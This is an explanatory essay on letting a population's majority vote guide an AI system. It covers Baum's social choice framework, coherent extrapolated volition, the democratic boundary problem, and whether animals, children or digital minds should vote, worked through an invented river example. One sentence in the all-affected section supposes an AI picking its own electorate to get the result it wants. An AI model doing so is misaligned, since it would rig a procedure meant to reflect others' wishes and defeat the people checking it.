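# Majority voting by a whole population as a decision procedure for an AI, and the problem of who counts as a voter

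## Letting a population's majority decide for an AI

In majority voting, a group chooses between options by counting the members who prefer each one and taking the option with more support. Some writers on artificial intelligence have considered using it, or something like it, to decide what an AI system should do, so that the system follows the preferences of a whole population instead of the moral views of its designers or the orders of its owner. The study of procedures that derive one group decision from many individual views is called social choice. It dates from the work of the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951.

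Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises what it describes as the traditional view, which is related to majority voting, that AI systems should follow the aggregate preferences of humans. The theoretical argument for this view usually starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem makes some assumptions about rational choice under risk, and also assumes that if every human prefers one outcome to another, so should the AI. It follows that the AI should rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with a fixed weight for each person. This sum depends on how strongly people want things, which a majority vote ignores, so Harsanyi's argument does not by itself justify letting the majority decide.

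Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes systems that continuously collect people's preferences and combine them into each decision from a democratic approach, in which people discuss and vote on the principles that will govern the system. A majority is counted the same way in both, but a single vote on principles has higher stakes because a bad result affects everything the system does afterwards.

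### From an electorate to an action

Either way, the procedure has the same steps. First, somebody fixes the electorate, the set of beings whose preferences count. The system or its operators then obtain a ballot, which is a ranking of the options, for each member. The voter may cast it, the system may infer it from the voter's behaviour, or a proxy may supply it for a being that cannot cast its own. An aggregation rule then turns the ballots into one decision. Finally, the AI acts, and its action may change the population it just consulted.

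The designer of an AI that follows a majority vote has to specify rules that human elections mostly settle by convention. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts these decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how those views are identified) and aggregation (how they are combined).

A being has standing if its preferences or values count in the procedure that guides the AI. Baum's main example is a self-driving car. A car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants gives standing only to them, although driving faster uses more energy and the pollution affects everyone. Baum cites work by Mersky and Samaras in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming, a nontrivial difference across all the world's cars.

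A designer has to choose how to measure what each voter values, and that choice may well determine the answer. Suppose one of the car's owners is an environmentalist who drives fast. If the car records her driving, it learns to go fast, but if it gives her a questionnaire, it learns to save energy. Either method could arguably capture her true view. Baum cites a review by Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Baum attributes much of that spread to differences in method.

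Aggregation can go wrong even when nobody has chosen a rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its exchanges with Twitter users, so the people who wrote to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Baum suggests that giving each individual one vote might have worked better. But rules that treat all voters equally can still pick different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) counts one set of ballots on three options in three ways and gets a different winner each time. The Borda count awards points for each place in a ranking. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results in order, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

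Baum argues that a designer can't leave the question of who gets a vote entirely to the system. A social choice process can consider that question, but how it does so depends on how somebody set it up. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The best-known proposal with this structure is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very powerful AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were closer to the people they wish to be. Everyone now alive counts as a voter, but the votes are predictions of what people would want after all that reflection, because Yudkowsky thinks their actual decisions often fail to match it. The AI acts where these predicted wishes cohere, meaning that there is strong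 and settled agreement that no strong disagreement offsets. Where people would still diverge, it leaves matters alone; Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives pizza toppings as an example. CEV therefore requires all three of Baum's choices, but it isn't majority rule, since Yudkowsky allows a strong preference of 10% of humanity to outweigh a muddled preference of 60%.

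Yudkowsky had already granted much of Baum's point, writing that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He also offered a partial solution, in which the process begins with living humans, and their majority may later choose to admit chimpanzees. An electorate can correct its own omissions this way, but only those its first members come to regret, because the chimpanzees have no say in whether they join.

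### Why hand the decision to society

Baum identifies three reasons for letting a population decide for an AI. One is procedural fairness: individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them, and designers who build their own ethics into a widely used system impose it on people who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky likewise calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" and says their job doesn't entitle them from the outset to a bigger vote than other people.

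Another reason to build a system that learns society's views is to avoid doing moral philosophy. Some designers hope that such a system will turn out ethical without their having to think about ethics. Baum calls this the abstention justification. A more thoughtful version, which he takes from Muehlhauser and Helm, is that every moral theory humans have produced so far faces serious objections, and a superintelligent AI might do better.

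The remaining reason is the wisdom of crowds. Many people together may reach better results than one person alone, because each contributes something that the others missed and because individual quirks cancel out. (If large parts of humanity have base preferences, as Nick Bostrom has warned they might, the crowd will make things worse.)

Baum objects that "better results" needs a standard, and that the standard cannot come from the crowd, because judging the crowd's views by those same views would be circular. It has to come from an ethical view that the designer holds before any vote, but the argument from fairness is meant to keep such views out of the machine. Voting theory supports the structure of Baum's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that majority rule is good at tracking the truth under certain conditions, but a vote can do this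 only where there is a truth to track.

Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers could reply that the designer need not know them, as long as most voters lean towards them. This reply is coherent but hard to support with evidence. Showing that crowds lean towards the right moral answers would require checking their votes against answers obtained in some other way, which brings back the need for an independent standard. The case for trusting crowds is stronger on matters of fact, such as how much a crop will yield, because their estimates can eventually be checked against the harvest.

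The abstention justification is the weakest, because a designer who chooses an electorate, a way of measuring values and a counting rule is making moral choices. Baum concludes that this justification fails. The fairness justification holds in a weaker form, since voting reduces how much of their own ethics designers impose but does not eliminate it. The reduction may be small where the choice of electorate already determines the winner.

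A designer who gives up on voting and builds in a fixed moral theory instead, say one that maximises the welfare of all sentient beings, must still decide whether future generations and AI systems count. Baum thinks these questions can matter more than whether the AI consults society at all. This seems the most useful part of his argument, since it applies to people on both sides of the dispute.

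Gabriel reports further reasons for voting in particular. Majority rule tends to let more people live under rules they have endorsed, which respects their autonomy, and giving each person one vote expresses their equality. A vote can also make a decision legitimate because people have actively endorsed it, and Gabriel suggests that AI systems operating on a national or international scale may need this kind of legitimacy. These are good reasons to count voters equally, but they are much less useful for deciding who should have a vote.

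### A river and three options

In an invented example, an AI controls the water of a river and must choose whether to irrigate farms with it (A), leave the river wild (B) or cool a data centre (C). The decision concerns 1,000 humans, who disagree about it, and 4,000 fish that now live in the river. It also concerns 2,000 people who will exist only if the AI irrigates the farms, and 6,000 digital minds that will run only if it cools the data centre. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has, or may have, interests of its own.

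| Group | Number | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who put farms first | 450 | A over B over C |
| Humans who put the wild river first | 350 | B over C over A |
| Humans who put the data centre first | 200 | C over A over B |
| Fish living in the river | 4,000 | B over A over C |
| People who will exist only under A | 2,000 | A first, indifferent between B and C |
| Digital minds that will run only under C | 6,000 | C first, indifferent between A and B |

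Suppose the designer counts only the humans as voters. The simplest way to count their ballots is pairwise majority, which compares the options two at a time. Option X beats option Y if more voters rank X above Y than Y above X.

The farms (A) beat the wild river (B) by 650 to 350, because the 450 humans who put the farms first are joined by the 200 who put the data centre (C) first and the farms second. The wild river beats the data centre by 800 to 200, because the 450 side with the 350 who put the river first. But the data centre beats the farms by 550 to 450, even though the farms beat the river and the river beats the data centre, because the 350 rank the farms last and so side with the 200.

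This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is a majority cycle. An option that beats every other option by pairwise majority is a Condorcet winner, and this electorate does not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a slightly looser definition, under which a Condorcet winner may tie with some of its rivals, but there are no ties here, so the result is the same. Each voter has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined. Baum gets the same cycle from just three individuals, one for each of the human rankings in the table.

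This is a practical problem for an AI ordered to do what the majority prefers. If it irrigates the farms, 550 of the 1,000 humans would rather it had cooled the data centre. If it cools the data centre, 800 would rather it had left the river wild, and if it leaves the river wild, 650 would rather it had irrigated the farms. Every voter has a best option, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains of such cases, pairwise majority voting does not give the group one. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes that AI systems follow whatever social preferences are clearly established and treat the rest as open. To apply this to the river, someone would first have to decide which of the three majorities to disregard. Other voting methods have problems too, since Arrow's theorem shows that no method of ranking three or more options from voters' rankings can satisfy every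 condition on a short list of mild ones.

Weighted majority rule, which counts some votes more than others, can break the cycle. Suppose the 350 humans who put the wild river first live on its banks, and the designer doubles their votes for that reason. With the same ballots, B then beats A by 700 to 650 and C by 1,150 to 200, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

The doubling would need a justification from outside the vote, and rival schemes are easy to find. An unsigned comment on the Arbital page lists several: equal weight for every living person, for every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived; weight in proportion to present influence in the world; and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. Excluding a group from the electorate is also a weighting scheme, because it gives that group's votes a weight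 of zero. The humans-only count excluded the fish, the people who depend on the farms for their existence, and the digital minds.

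## Principles for deciding who may vote

The majority preferences of the humans in the river example form a cycle, so counting humans alone produces no winner. Adding another group to the electorate produces one, but which option wins depends on the group added. The table shows the same ballots counted under five electorates, where A is irrigating the farms, B is leaving the river wild and C is cooling the data centre. Each cell gives the votes for the first option named, then the second. Voters who are indifferent between the two add to neither side. The "future people" are the 2,000 who will exist only if the AI irrigates the farms.

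| Electorate | Members | A against B | B against C | A against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 | 650–350 | 800–200 | 450–550 | None (cycle) |
| Humans and future people | 3,000 | 2,650–350 | 800–200 | 2,450–550 | A |
| Humans and fish | 5,000 | 650–4,350 | 4,800–200 | 4,450–550 | B |
| Humans and digital minds | 7,000 | 650–350 | 800–6,200 | 450–6,550 | C |
| Everyone | 13,000 | 2,650–4,350 | 4,800–6,200 | 6,450–6,550 | C |

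Each voter's preferences are the same in every row. Including everyone does not make the result secure, because the data centre beats the farms by only 100 votes out of 13,000. If the data centre were going to run 101 fewer digital minds, the farms would beat it by one vote. The wild river would still beat the farms and the data centre would still beat the river, so the largest electorate would have a cycle too.

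### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

A vote on who belongs to the electorate requires an earlier decision about who may take part in that vote, and putting that decision to a vote would require another electorate. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem, after a 1983 paper by Frederick Whelan. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about who belongs to the deciding group, because every democratic method presupposes such a group. He hoped that admitting this would moderate claims that democracy is the only source of legitimate government.

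In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses Northern Ireland as an example of a dispute over who should vote. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. An estimated 96% of Northern Ireland's Catholics supported the agreement, but only 52% of its Protestants did. An old-style unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have called either electorate gerrymandered, though both could be sincere democrats. A referendum on who should vote would have raised the same disagreement.

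An electorate approves itself if its members, when asked who should vote, would choose the electorate they already form. This shows at least that the members consent to the arrangement, but too many electorates pass this test for self-approval alone to settle who should vote. For example, humans may vote for a humans-only electorate, and a wider group may vote to include all its own members.

In the river example, suppose that voters care only about the river, and so support whichever electorate would choose the option they prefer. They must choose between an electorate of humans and fish, which would leave the river wild, and one of humans and digital minds, which would cool the data centre. The first electorate would vote for itself by 4,800 to 200, and the second would vote for itself by 6,200 to 800.

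This is bound to happen whenever an electorate has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. A majority of the electorate will always vote to keep the decision rather than hand it to a group that would choose something else. The only electorate in the table that can fail the test is the humans alone. If a tie-breaking rule chose the farms, 550 of the 1,000 humans would prefer the data centre and would vote to admit the digital minds to get it. The humans would fail because their preferences form a cycle, whether or not they had wrongly excluded anyone. So an electorate's approval of itself is not evidence that it is the right one.

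Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, thinks Whelan gave up too soon. Arrhenius distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as a moral ideal. People who adopt it as a method do so to serve some further goal, and that goal also determines who should vote. A utilitarian, for instance, should favour whichever electorate produces the most well-being. He suggests understanding the moral ideal as a just distribution of influence, and such an ideal should itself determine who is owed influence.

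On this view, the designer's reason for holding a vote should also determine who votes. A designer who trusts crowds to judge well has reason to admit anyone who judges well, including people with nothing to gain or lose, while one who cares about fairness has reason to admit anyone with something at stake. This stops the regress of voting on who may vote, but it relies on a moral view that nobody voted for.

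### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle is that everyone whose relevant interests are affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of it in 1970. Arrhenius supports it by pointing out that Icelanders have no stake in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but do have a stake in which hairspray Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer. He also imagines Americans voting to test a nuclear weapon near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico, rather than over Nevada, where it would harm Americans. There would be nothing wrong with that decision if territory determined who may vote.

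Fung and Gray observe that many theories of democracy assume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) collects eleven working papers on the alternatives. In one of them, Robert Goodin argues that territory was only ever a proxy for who is affected by a decision. People used to interact mainly with their neighbours, so an electorate of neighbours included most of the people a decision affected. Globalisation has made this a poor approximation, and it is even worse for an AI that serves users in one country and draws its energy, data and customers from others.

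Dahl noticed that the principle could give people a claim to vote in another country's elections. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl advised his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd.

Goodin took this further in 2007, arguing that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. If the AI leaves the river wild, arguably nobody is any better or worse off, but if it irrigates the farms, the fish lose their habitat. Nobody could therefore draw up the list of voters until the vote was over. Including everyone whom any of the options might affect would avoid this problem, but the electorate would then depend on the list of options, and whoever wrote that list would be choosing the voters. Adding a fourth option, such as piping the water to a city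 in the next valley, would give the city's residents a vote on the river even if nobody supported the pipe.

To prevent this, Goodin would also count the options that could have been on the list, which pushes the electorate towards including practically everyone. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts that having no limit on who votes could be justified in an ideal world, although there should still be limits on what they vote about. An AI that can act anywhere always has options that would affect distant people, so on Goodin's version of the principle, the whole world would vote on everything it did, including what it does with this river.

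In a joint paper in the collection, Goodin and Arrhenius set out an argument that it would not matter if people with nothing at stake voted too. The argument assumes that people vote purely on their interests, which Goodin and Arrhenius admit is a big "if". Those without an interest would then abstain or vote at random, and the random votes would cancel out.

Random votes cancel only approximately, however. When *N* people choose between two options by tossing a coin, the typical gap between the two totals is about the square root of *N*. Ten thousand such voters would typically produce a gap of 100 votes, which equals the data centre's lead over the farms in the full electorate. They would reverse that result about 16% of the time. With eight billion such voters, the typical gap is about 89,000 votes, and the 13,000 beings with a stake in the river would lose about 44% of the time even if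 they all agreed. The problem disappears if the outsiders abstain, but an AI that infers a ballot for everyone must be able to record indifference. If it guesses instead, it may add billions of nearly random votes.

Whelan also objected that the principle requires a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers that this is a problem only if the principle is used as a working method, since an ideal that is impractical for daily use can still help people choose between imperfect institutions. An AI might even be able to apply the principle directly, because software that infers ballots could assemble a new electorate each time. But an AI that decides for itself whom each action affects could choose the voters to get the result it wants, so it would need close checking.

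David Miller, also in the collection, doubts that having interests at stake is enough to give someone a vote. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to fair consideration by the committee. Similarly, an AI that screens job applications should consider the applicants fairly but should not poll them. *Who Should Decide?* also separates who makes a decision from what the decision makers should take into account.

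Miller's examples show that being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a vote. They work, though, because the committee can judge the candidates by a recognised standard, merit, without asking them. An AI has no such standard for weighing farms against a wild river. If it takes a group's interests into account without giving the group a vote, someone outside the group has to decide how much those interests count, just as parliaments elected only by men could claim to take account of women's interests.

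### Votes in proportion to stakes

So far, each being has had one vote or none. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A being's stake is how much better or worse off it is under one option than under another. Suppose the 450 humans who put the farms first would lose their livelihoods without the water, and therefore have three times as much at stake as the other humans. Each of their votes then counts three times. The farms beat the wild river by 1,550 to 350 and the data centre by 1,350 to 550, so the humans-only electorate now has a Condorcet winner.

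Weighting votes by stake removes the need for a sharp line between voters and non-voters. The whole world can vote on the river, and the votes of people with no stake in it will have no weight. The designer instead needs a way to measure stakes, and anyone the AI asks about their stake has a reason to exaggerate it.

Very small stakes can also add up. Imagine that the data centre would make a search service slightly faster for a billion people, each with a hundred-thousandth of the stake of a being in the original electorate. Together they would have the weight of 10,000 votes, more than the farms' entire support of 6,450. A designer who adopts proportional weights has decided that a slightly faster search can outweigh people's livelihoods, though it is far from obvious that it should. In another of the collected papers, Arrhenius shows that some versions of the principle lead to total utilitarianism,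 the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares this kind of weighting with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. Under proportional weighting, someone's weight in each decision depends on how much it affects them relative to others, regardless of their power in other decisions. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power and let them distribute it across decisions as they like. An AI using their scheme would not have to compare one person's stakes with another's, because voters would show what matters to them by how they distributed their votes. But someone the AI affects a thousand times a year would get no more total power than someone it affects once.

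### The all-subjected principle

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which everyone subject to a decision or law should have a say in it. A law differs from other influences on people's lives because the state can force them to comply. Miller explains that this power creates a risk of domination, and that a vote offers some protection against it.

Vuko Andrić starts from the idea that democracy is self-government. A group governs itself only if its members are exactly the people it governs. Since governing democratically consists of making democratic decisions over people, a group should be entitled to make such a decision only if it includes everyone over whom it makes the decision and nobody else. If making a decision "over" people means binding or coercing them, the all-subjected principle follows; if it means affecting them, the all-affected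 principle does. Andrić argues that binding and coercing are closer to what "governing" means. This seems right, since a neighbour's noisy party affects people without governing them.

Andrić's argument is about what people commit themselves to when they use the word "democracy". He allows that someone who prefers a different electorate could favour "quasi-democracy" instead. A designer who wants an AI to be fair and does not mind what anyone calls the procedure can take that option and lose little by it.

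It is also hard to say who is subject to a law. Ludvig Beckman, another defender of the principle, points out that the term could cover people who have a duty under the law or people whom its institutions can coerce. Goodin and Arrhenius try several definitions and find problems with each. One of their examples is a Bavarian law on how to make sausages. On a narrow reading, only people who make sausages in Bavaria have a duty to make them properly. They alone are then subject to the law, and the people who eat the sausages get no vote. On a wide reading, everyone in the world has a duty to make sausages properly if they make them in Bavaria, so everyone should get a vote on the law.

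A mixture of the two gives more familiar results. It treats the law's territorial limits narrowly and its other conditions widely, so that all Bavarians vote on sausages and nobody else does. But this takes for granted the borders that the principle was supposed to justify. It also would not help with an AI that operates everywhere, because no territory would limit the electorate.

Some national laws, such as the USA PATRIOT Act's ban on giving material support to terrorists, apply to everyone in the world. If people may vote on any law they are subject to, everyone on Earth seems entitled to vote on that ban. Miller replies that subjection counts only if it actually shapes a person's life, which a hypothetical prosecution by a foreign government does not. This is a good answer for ordinary states, whose police seldom reach foreigners. It would fail for an AI powerful enough to enforce its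 rules on anyone, because everyone would then live under its control in Miller's sense.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI may act without making any rules. Goodin and Arrhenius observe that governments can go to war, leave treaties and close borders without passing a law, and that people should presumably have democratic control over these decisions too. An AI could likewise divert a river without giving anybody a new legal duty, and if only the people whom a rule binds may vote, nobody could vote on the diversion. If the AI did make a rule, such as requiring permits to take water, the narrow reading would give votes to the farmers and the data centre's owners but not to people who drink the water downstream.

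Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating subjection as one particularly important way of being affected. This seems the best way to apply the idea of subjection to AI. When a system enforces rules, for instance by removing people's posts or deciding who gets a permit, the people subject to those rules have an especially strong claim to a vote. In other cases, the all-affected principle has to determine who may vote.

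### Changing what the AI may decide

Miller argues that both principles for deciding who should vote are applied too late, after somebody has settled what the deciding body may decide, which he calls its scope, and where and to whom its decisions apply, which he calls its domain. When the voters do not match the people living with the decision, one remedy is to add voters, and another is to narrow the body's scope or domain. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not about health services, and this does not make it undemocratic.

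Miller would draw the boundaries of the electorate to promote political equality and solidarity. Equality favours a stable group that makes many decisions together. Any single vote has losers, but over a long series each member can expect to influence the outcome more often than not, unless the same majority wins every time. Solidarity makes losers more willing to comply and winners less willing to impose divisive policies.

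The full river electorate does badly by these standards. Its 6,000 digital minds are 46% of the voters and all want the same thing, so if they keep voting together they will need few allies to keep winning. Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue in the collection that neither principle excludes AIs from voting just because they are AIs, though the AIs would have to meet certain conditions. Under Miller's approach, we would ask whether these groups should be deciding together at all. The answer might be to leave decisions about the river to the people and animals that live on it, and to take the data centre off the agenda.

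This approach might mean that no single vote should govern an AI whose actions reach the whole world. Miller thinks states should generally stop making laws that apply to people outside their borders, and a designer could similarly forbid the AI to act on communities that have not agreed to it. This is sound advice for systems whose effects people can contain, but it is less useful for one whose ordinary operation changes the climate or the world economy, because every option then affects people who never agreed.

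Solidarity would also have a different role in such a system. A human government depends on most people obeying willingly, which gives the majority some reason to be considerate towards the minority. An AI that could enforce every decision would remove that reason, so the minority would depend even more on the majority's goodwill or on limits the designer had set in advance.

### Children and people with antisocial values

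Even if only humans can vote, there is disagreement about which humans to include. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15 and that elections routinely exclude them. Leaving them out could shift an AI's values. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people. That difference could matter a good deal for a chatbot, though it hardly matters for a self-driving car. In the river example, suppose that 250 of the 1,000 humans are children and that none of them puts the farms first. Without them, 450 of the remaining 750 put the farms first, so the cycle disappears and the farms win.

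Decisions affect children, and many laws bind them, so neither principle excludes them for their age alone. The usual reason for excluding them is lack of competence, which Arrhenius treats as a separate boundary problem. He points out that age is only a rough measure of competence and that the same age limit may not suit every kind of decision. The argument from competence is weaker when an AI runs the vote. It concerns the ability to cast a sensible ballot, and an AI can count preferences without a ballot, by inferring them or accepting them from a proxy such as a parent.

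Baum suggests that excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. That is too optimistic where parents and children disagree, and a parent of four has no more votes than a parent of one. Long-lasting decisions make the problem worse. Goodin and Arrhenius describe the American law that requires men to register for possible conscription at 18. A boy of 17 has no vote on it, although it will almost certainly apply to him within a year. A small child is in much the same position if an AI's policy lasts for decades, and will live under it longer than most of the people who chose it.

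Antisocial people might use their votes to do harm. Baum imagines them training self-driving cars to drive dangerously, and compares excluding them to how some democracies take the vote from convicted felons. But someone would have to define "antisocial", and he cites Michel Foucault's history of how much ideas of madness have changed.

Neither principle gives a clear reason to exclude prisoners. In 1830 the English writer William Cobbett defended denying the vote to the insane by arguing that the law demands no duty from them. By that reasoning a prisoner has as good a claim as anyone, since the law binds him and is punishing him for breaking it. Miller does find an exception within the all-affected principle. If people are given votes to promote overall welfare, then those whose "sinister interests" are opposed to the interests of most of the group have no claim to a vote.

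A few malicious voters pose little threat under majority rule with equal votes. A bloc of 1% can change the choice between two options only if everyone else is divided almost evenly. The danger grows if many people share the malicious preference, but excluding them would then mean overruling a large part of the population. It seems safer to limit what the AI may do than to exclude voters. If the AI must not torture anyone, however people vote, nobody has to find and exclude those who would vote for torture. This fits Goodin's view that even a democracy open to everyone should have limits on what it votes about.

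### Whether the AI could work it out

Baum argues that designers would not avoid these disputes by leaving them to the AI, because somebody would still have to set up the process, much as somebody has to choose the electorate for a vote on who votes.

The best reply is that a designer can set up the process without choosing a final list of voters. The designer could give the AI a provisional electorate and tell it to revise the list by weighing the arguments for and against including each group. Since these revisions would not depend on a vote, the AI would not need another electorate to approve each change. If systems that began with different electorates all ended with the same one, the designer's initial choice would hardly matter.

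Different electorates need not converge when voters follow their interests, because each can confirm itself, as in the river example. British history gives another reason to doubt that they would converge. Before the Great Reform Act of 1832, a newspaper called the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that people who gained the vote would help others to gain it. Goodin recounts that the new middle-class voters were in no hurry to do so. Still, men did eventually vote to enfranchise women, so people sometimes agree to share power when the case is strong enough.

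An AI that cared only about the arguments might be less biased than any of these voters. But its ideas of what an interest is and what makes an argument good would still come from its design and training. In a related point about the all-affected principle, Arrhenius argues that nobody can tell whether an institution is democratic enough without knowing what interests people have. Two AIs with different ideas of what an interest is could both reason carefully and still disagree about whether fish should vote.

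Baum is therefore right that designers must make a moral choice about standing. But they may only have to decide how the AI should assess a claim to vote, not draw up the final electorate themselves. They can also make mistakes easier to correct by forbidding irreversible actions while a serious claim remains unsettled. For example, the AI could not drain a river while it was still deciding whether the fish there should count as voters.

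## Animals, plants and ecosystems as voters

In the river example, the humans' votes alone produce a cycle, but the wild river wins clearly if each of the 4,000 fish also gets one full vote. To defend that result, a designer would have to show that fish should have standing, that somebody can find out how they rank the options, and that a fish's vote should count as much as a human's.

### Having interests and taking part

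A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. An agent, in the sense relevant to voting, can take part in a decision by weighing reasons, making proposals or casting a vote. Most adult humans are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and many people would say that fish are also patients but not agents.

People usually call an animal a moral patient because it is sentient, meaning that some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. Baum describes sentience as declining gradually across the animal kingdom. He calls the research on fish inconclusive, though he cites some evidence that crayfish are sentient.

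In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, the political theorist Rainer Bauböck accepts that animals may be our moral equals but doubts that they can be our political equals. Holding office and deliberating with strangers take knowledge and skills that people learn through political education and animals cannot learn. Animals might share decisions with people in a small community, but national governments would still make the laws it lived under.

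Bauböck was replying to Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who argue in *Political Animals* that many animals already practise politics. One of their examples is a troop of olive baboons with a strict hierarchy, whose dominant males died of tuberculosis. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative. Young males who joined from other troops learned these habits, which outlasted all the original survivors. This is good evidence that baboons learn social habits and pass them on, but ranking three water policies is a very different task.

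Donaldson and Kymlicka would make domesticated animals co-citizens who help to shape local life, but they don't want to give every animal a vote in human elections. They would treat wild animals as self-governing communities, and people would withdraw their territorial claims from many of the places where those animals live. If the river is remote enough for its fish to count as wild, the fish have a claim to the river, and perhaps the AI should not hold a vote on it at all. Miller's suggestion of taking some questions off the agenda supports a similar conclusion.

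An AI that infers ballots can count beings that could never take part in a human election. Inferring ballots would not satisfy Donaldson (2020), who argues in *Animal Agora* that domesticated animals must participate themselves and that considering their interests is not enough. When an AI estimates a fish's interests and enters the estimate as a vote, it treats the fish as a moral patient, a being whose interests count, but the fish does not participate. That may be enough if the purpose of the vote is to protect everyone the decision affects.

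### Direct standing or human concern

Baum uses farming to illustrate what can go wrong when animals have no direct standing. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and robots that learn their values only from humans could perpetuate the violence of factory farming. They could make it worse if they replace farmhands who felt some sympathy for the animals and learn from managers who feel none. Robots that also learned from the livestock might find gentler methods that produced just as much food. They might also find that some trade-offs are unavoidable, or even conclude that they should set the animals free.

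The alternative is to give standing only to humans and let animals benefit from whatever concern humans have for them. Under Yudkowsky's CEV, for example, the AI will protect animals if people's extrapolated wishes include protecting them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and he thinks it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than people do.

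Human concern for animals has achieved little so far. The RSPCA's *Where politics fails* describes animal-friendly policies as a side effect of representing human interests, and gives dog parks as an example. In 2006, the Netherlands became the first country to elect members of a party devoted mainly to animals to its national parliament. Four years later, according to *Animals in liberal democracies in theory and practice*, the party held 2 of the 150 seats in the lower house. People who vote for other parties may also care about animals, but evidently not enough to end factory farming.

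In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret proposes Sentientist CEV, which would count animals directly by extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings instead of only those of humans, using a detailed model of each mind. Yudkowsky thinks the risk of being wrong about which animals matter is a reason to leave them out, but Moret thinks a non-negligible chance of being sentient is enough to include them, because some chance of harming a being is worse than none.

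Moret argues mainly by analogy. Suppose an AI extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only the wishes of men. After ideal reflection, the executive or the men might care about everyone else as much as themselves. It would still be reckless for everyone else to rely on this, and under CEV animals would have to rely on humans in the same way. Moret thinks the animals' position is worse, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and because factory farming shows how badly humans can treat animals.

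He is most worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation that expanded into space might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations that contain suffering minds. Under CEV, only human sympathy would count against this, whereas under Sentientist CEV the victims' own wish not to suffer would count as soon as they existed.

One objection is that most people would vote against giving animals equal consideration, so imposing it would be undemocratic. Moret replies that this assumes only humans have a claim to representation, whereas the all-affected principle extends that claim to every sentient being. His reply is sound, since a humans-only vote can't establish that only humans should vote. But the proposal would still be unpopular, and he accepts that a backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

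When he discussed the paper online, one critic said that his argument was circular because it assumes that animal suffering matters in order to show that animals should count. He answered that he was addressing people who already accept that animals matter but think CEV protects them well enough. That is a fair defence, but it means the argument has little force for anyone who denies that animals matter.

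Another critic argued that people have a practical reason to count all humans and no such reason to count animals. Humans who are left out can band together against the builders or rush to build a rival AI, while animals cannot make threats or promises. "All humans" is also a stable place to draw the line, so nobody inside it needs to fear being excluded next. Moret pointed out that small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot bargain either, and that the argument would allow a laboratory to count only its own staff if it could get away with it. The critic can explain why children are included, since excluding them would make the line less stable. The laboratory case is harder for him because his argument makes standing depend on power, which a fair vote is supposed to prevent.

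The most damaging objection was that, with equal weights, human wishes would hardly affect the total, because there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each human. An ant also needs perhaps ten million times fewer resources than a human, so an AI could satisfy more wishes by replacing people with ants. Moret replied that he would multiply the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. He also expected a superintelligent AI to find an outcome that respected human wishes too, but he admitted that human extinction was not impossible. He said the exchange had made him less confident that anyone should implement the proposal, all things considered. His paper claims only that there are strong reasons for the proposal, which other reasons might outweigh.

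Moret's analogy shows that it is risky to rely on human sympathy for animals instead of giving them direct standing. But as the ant example shows, including animals as voters settles very little until someone decides how much each one's vote counts.

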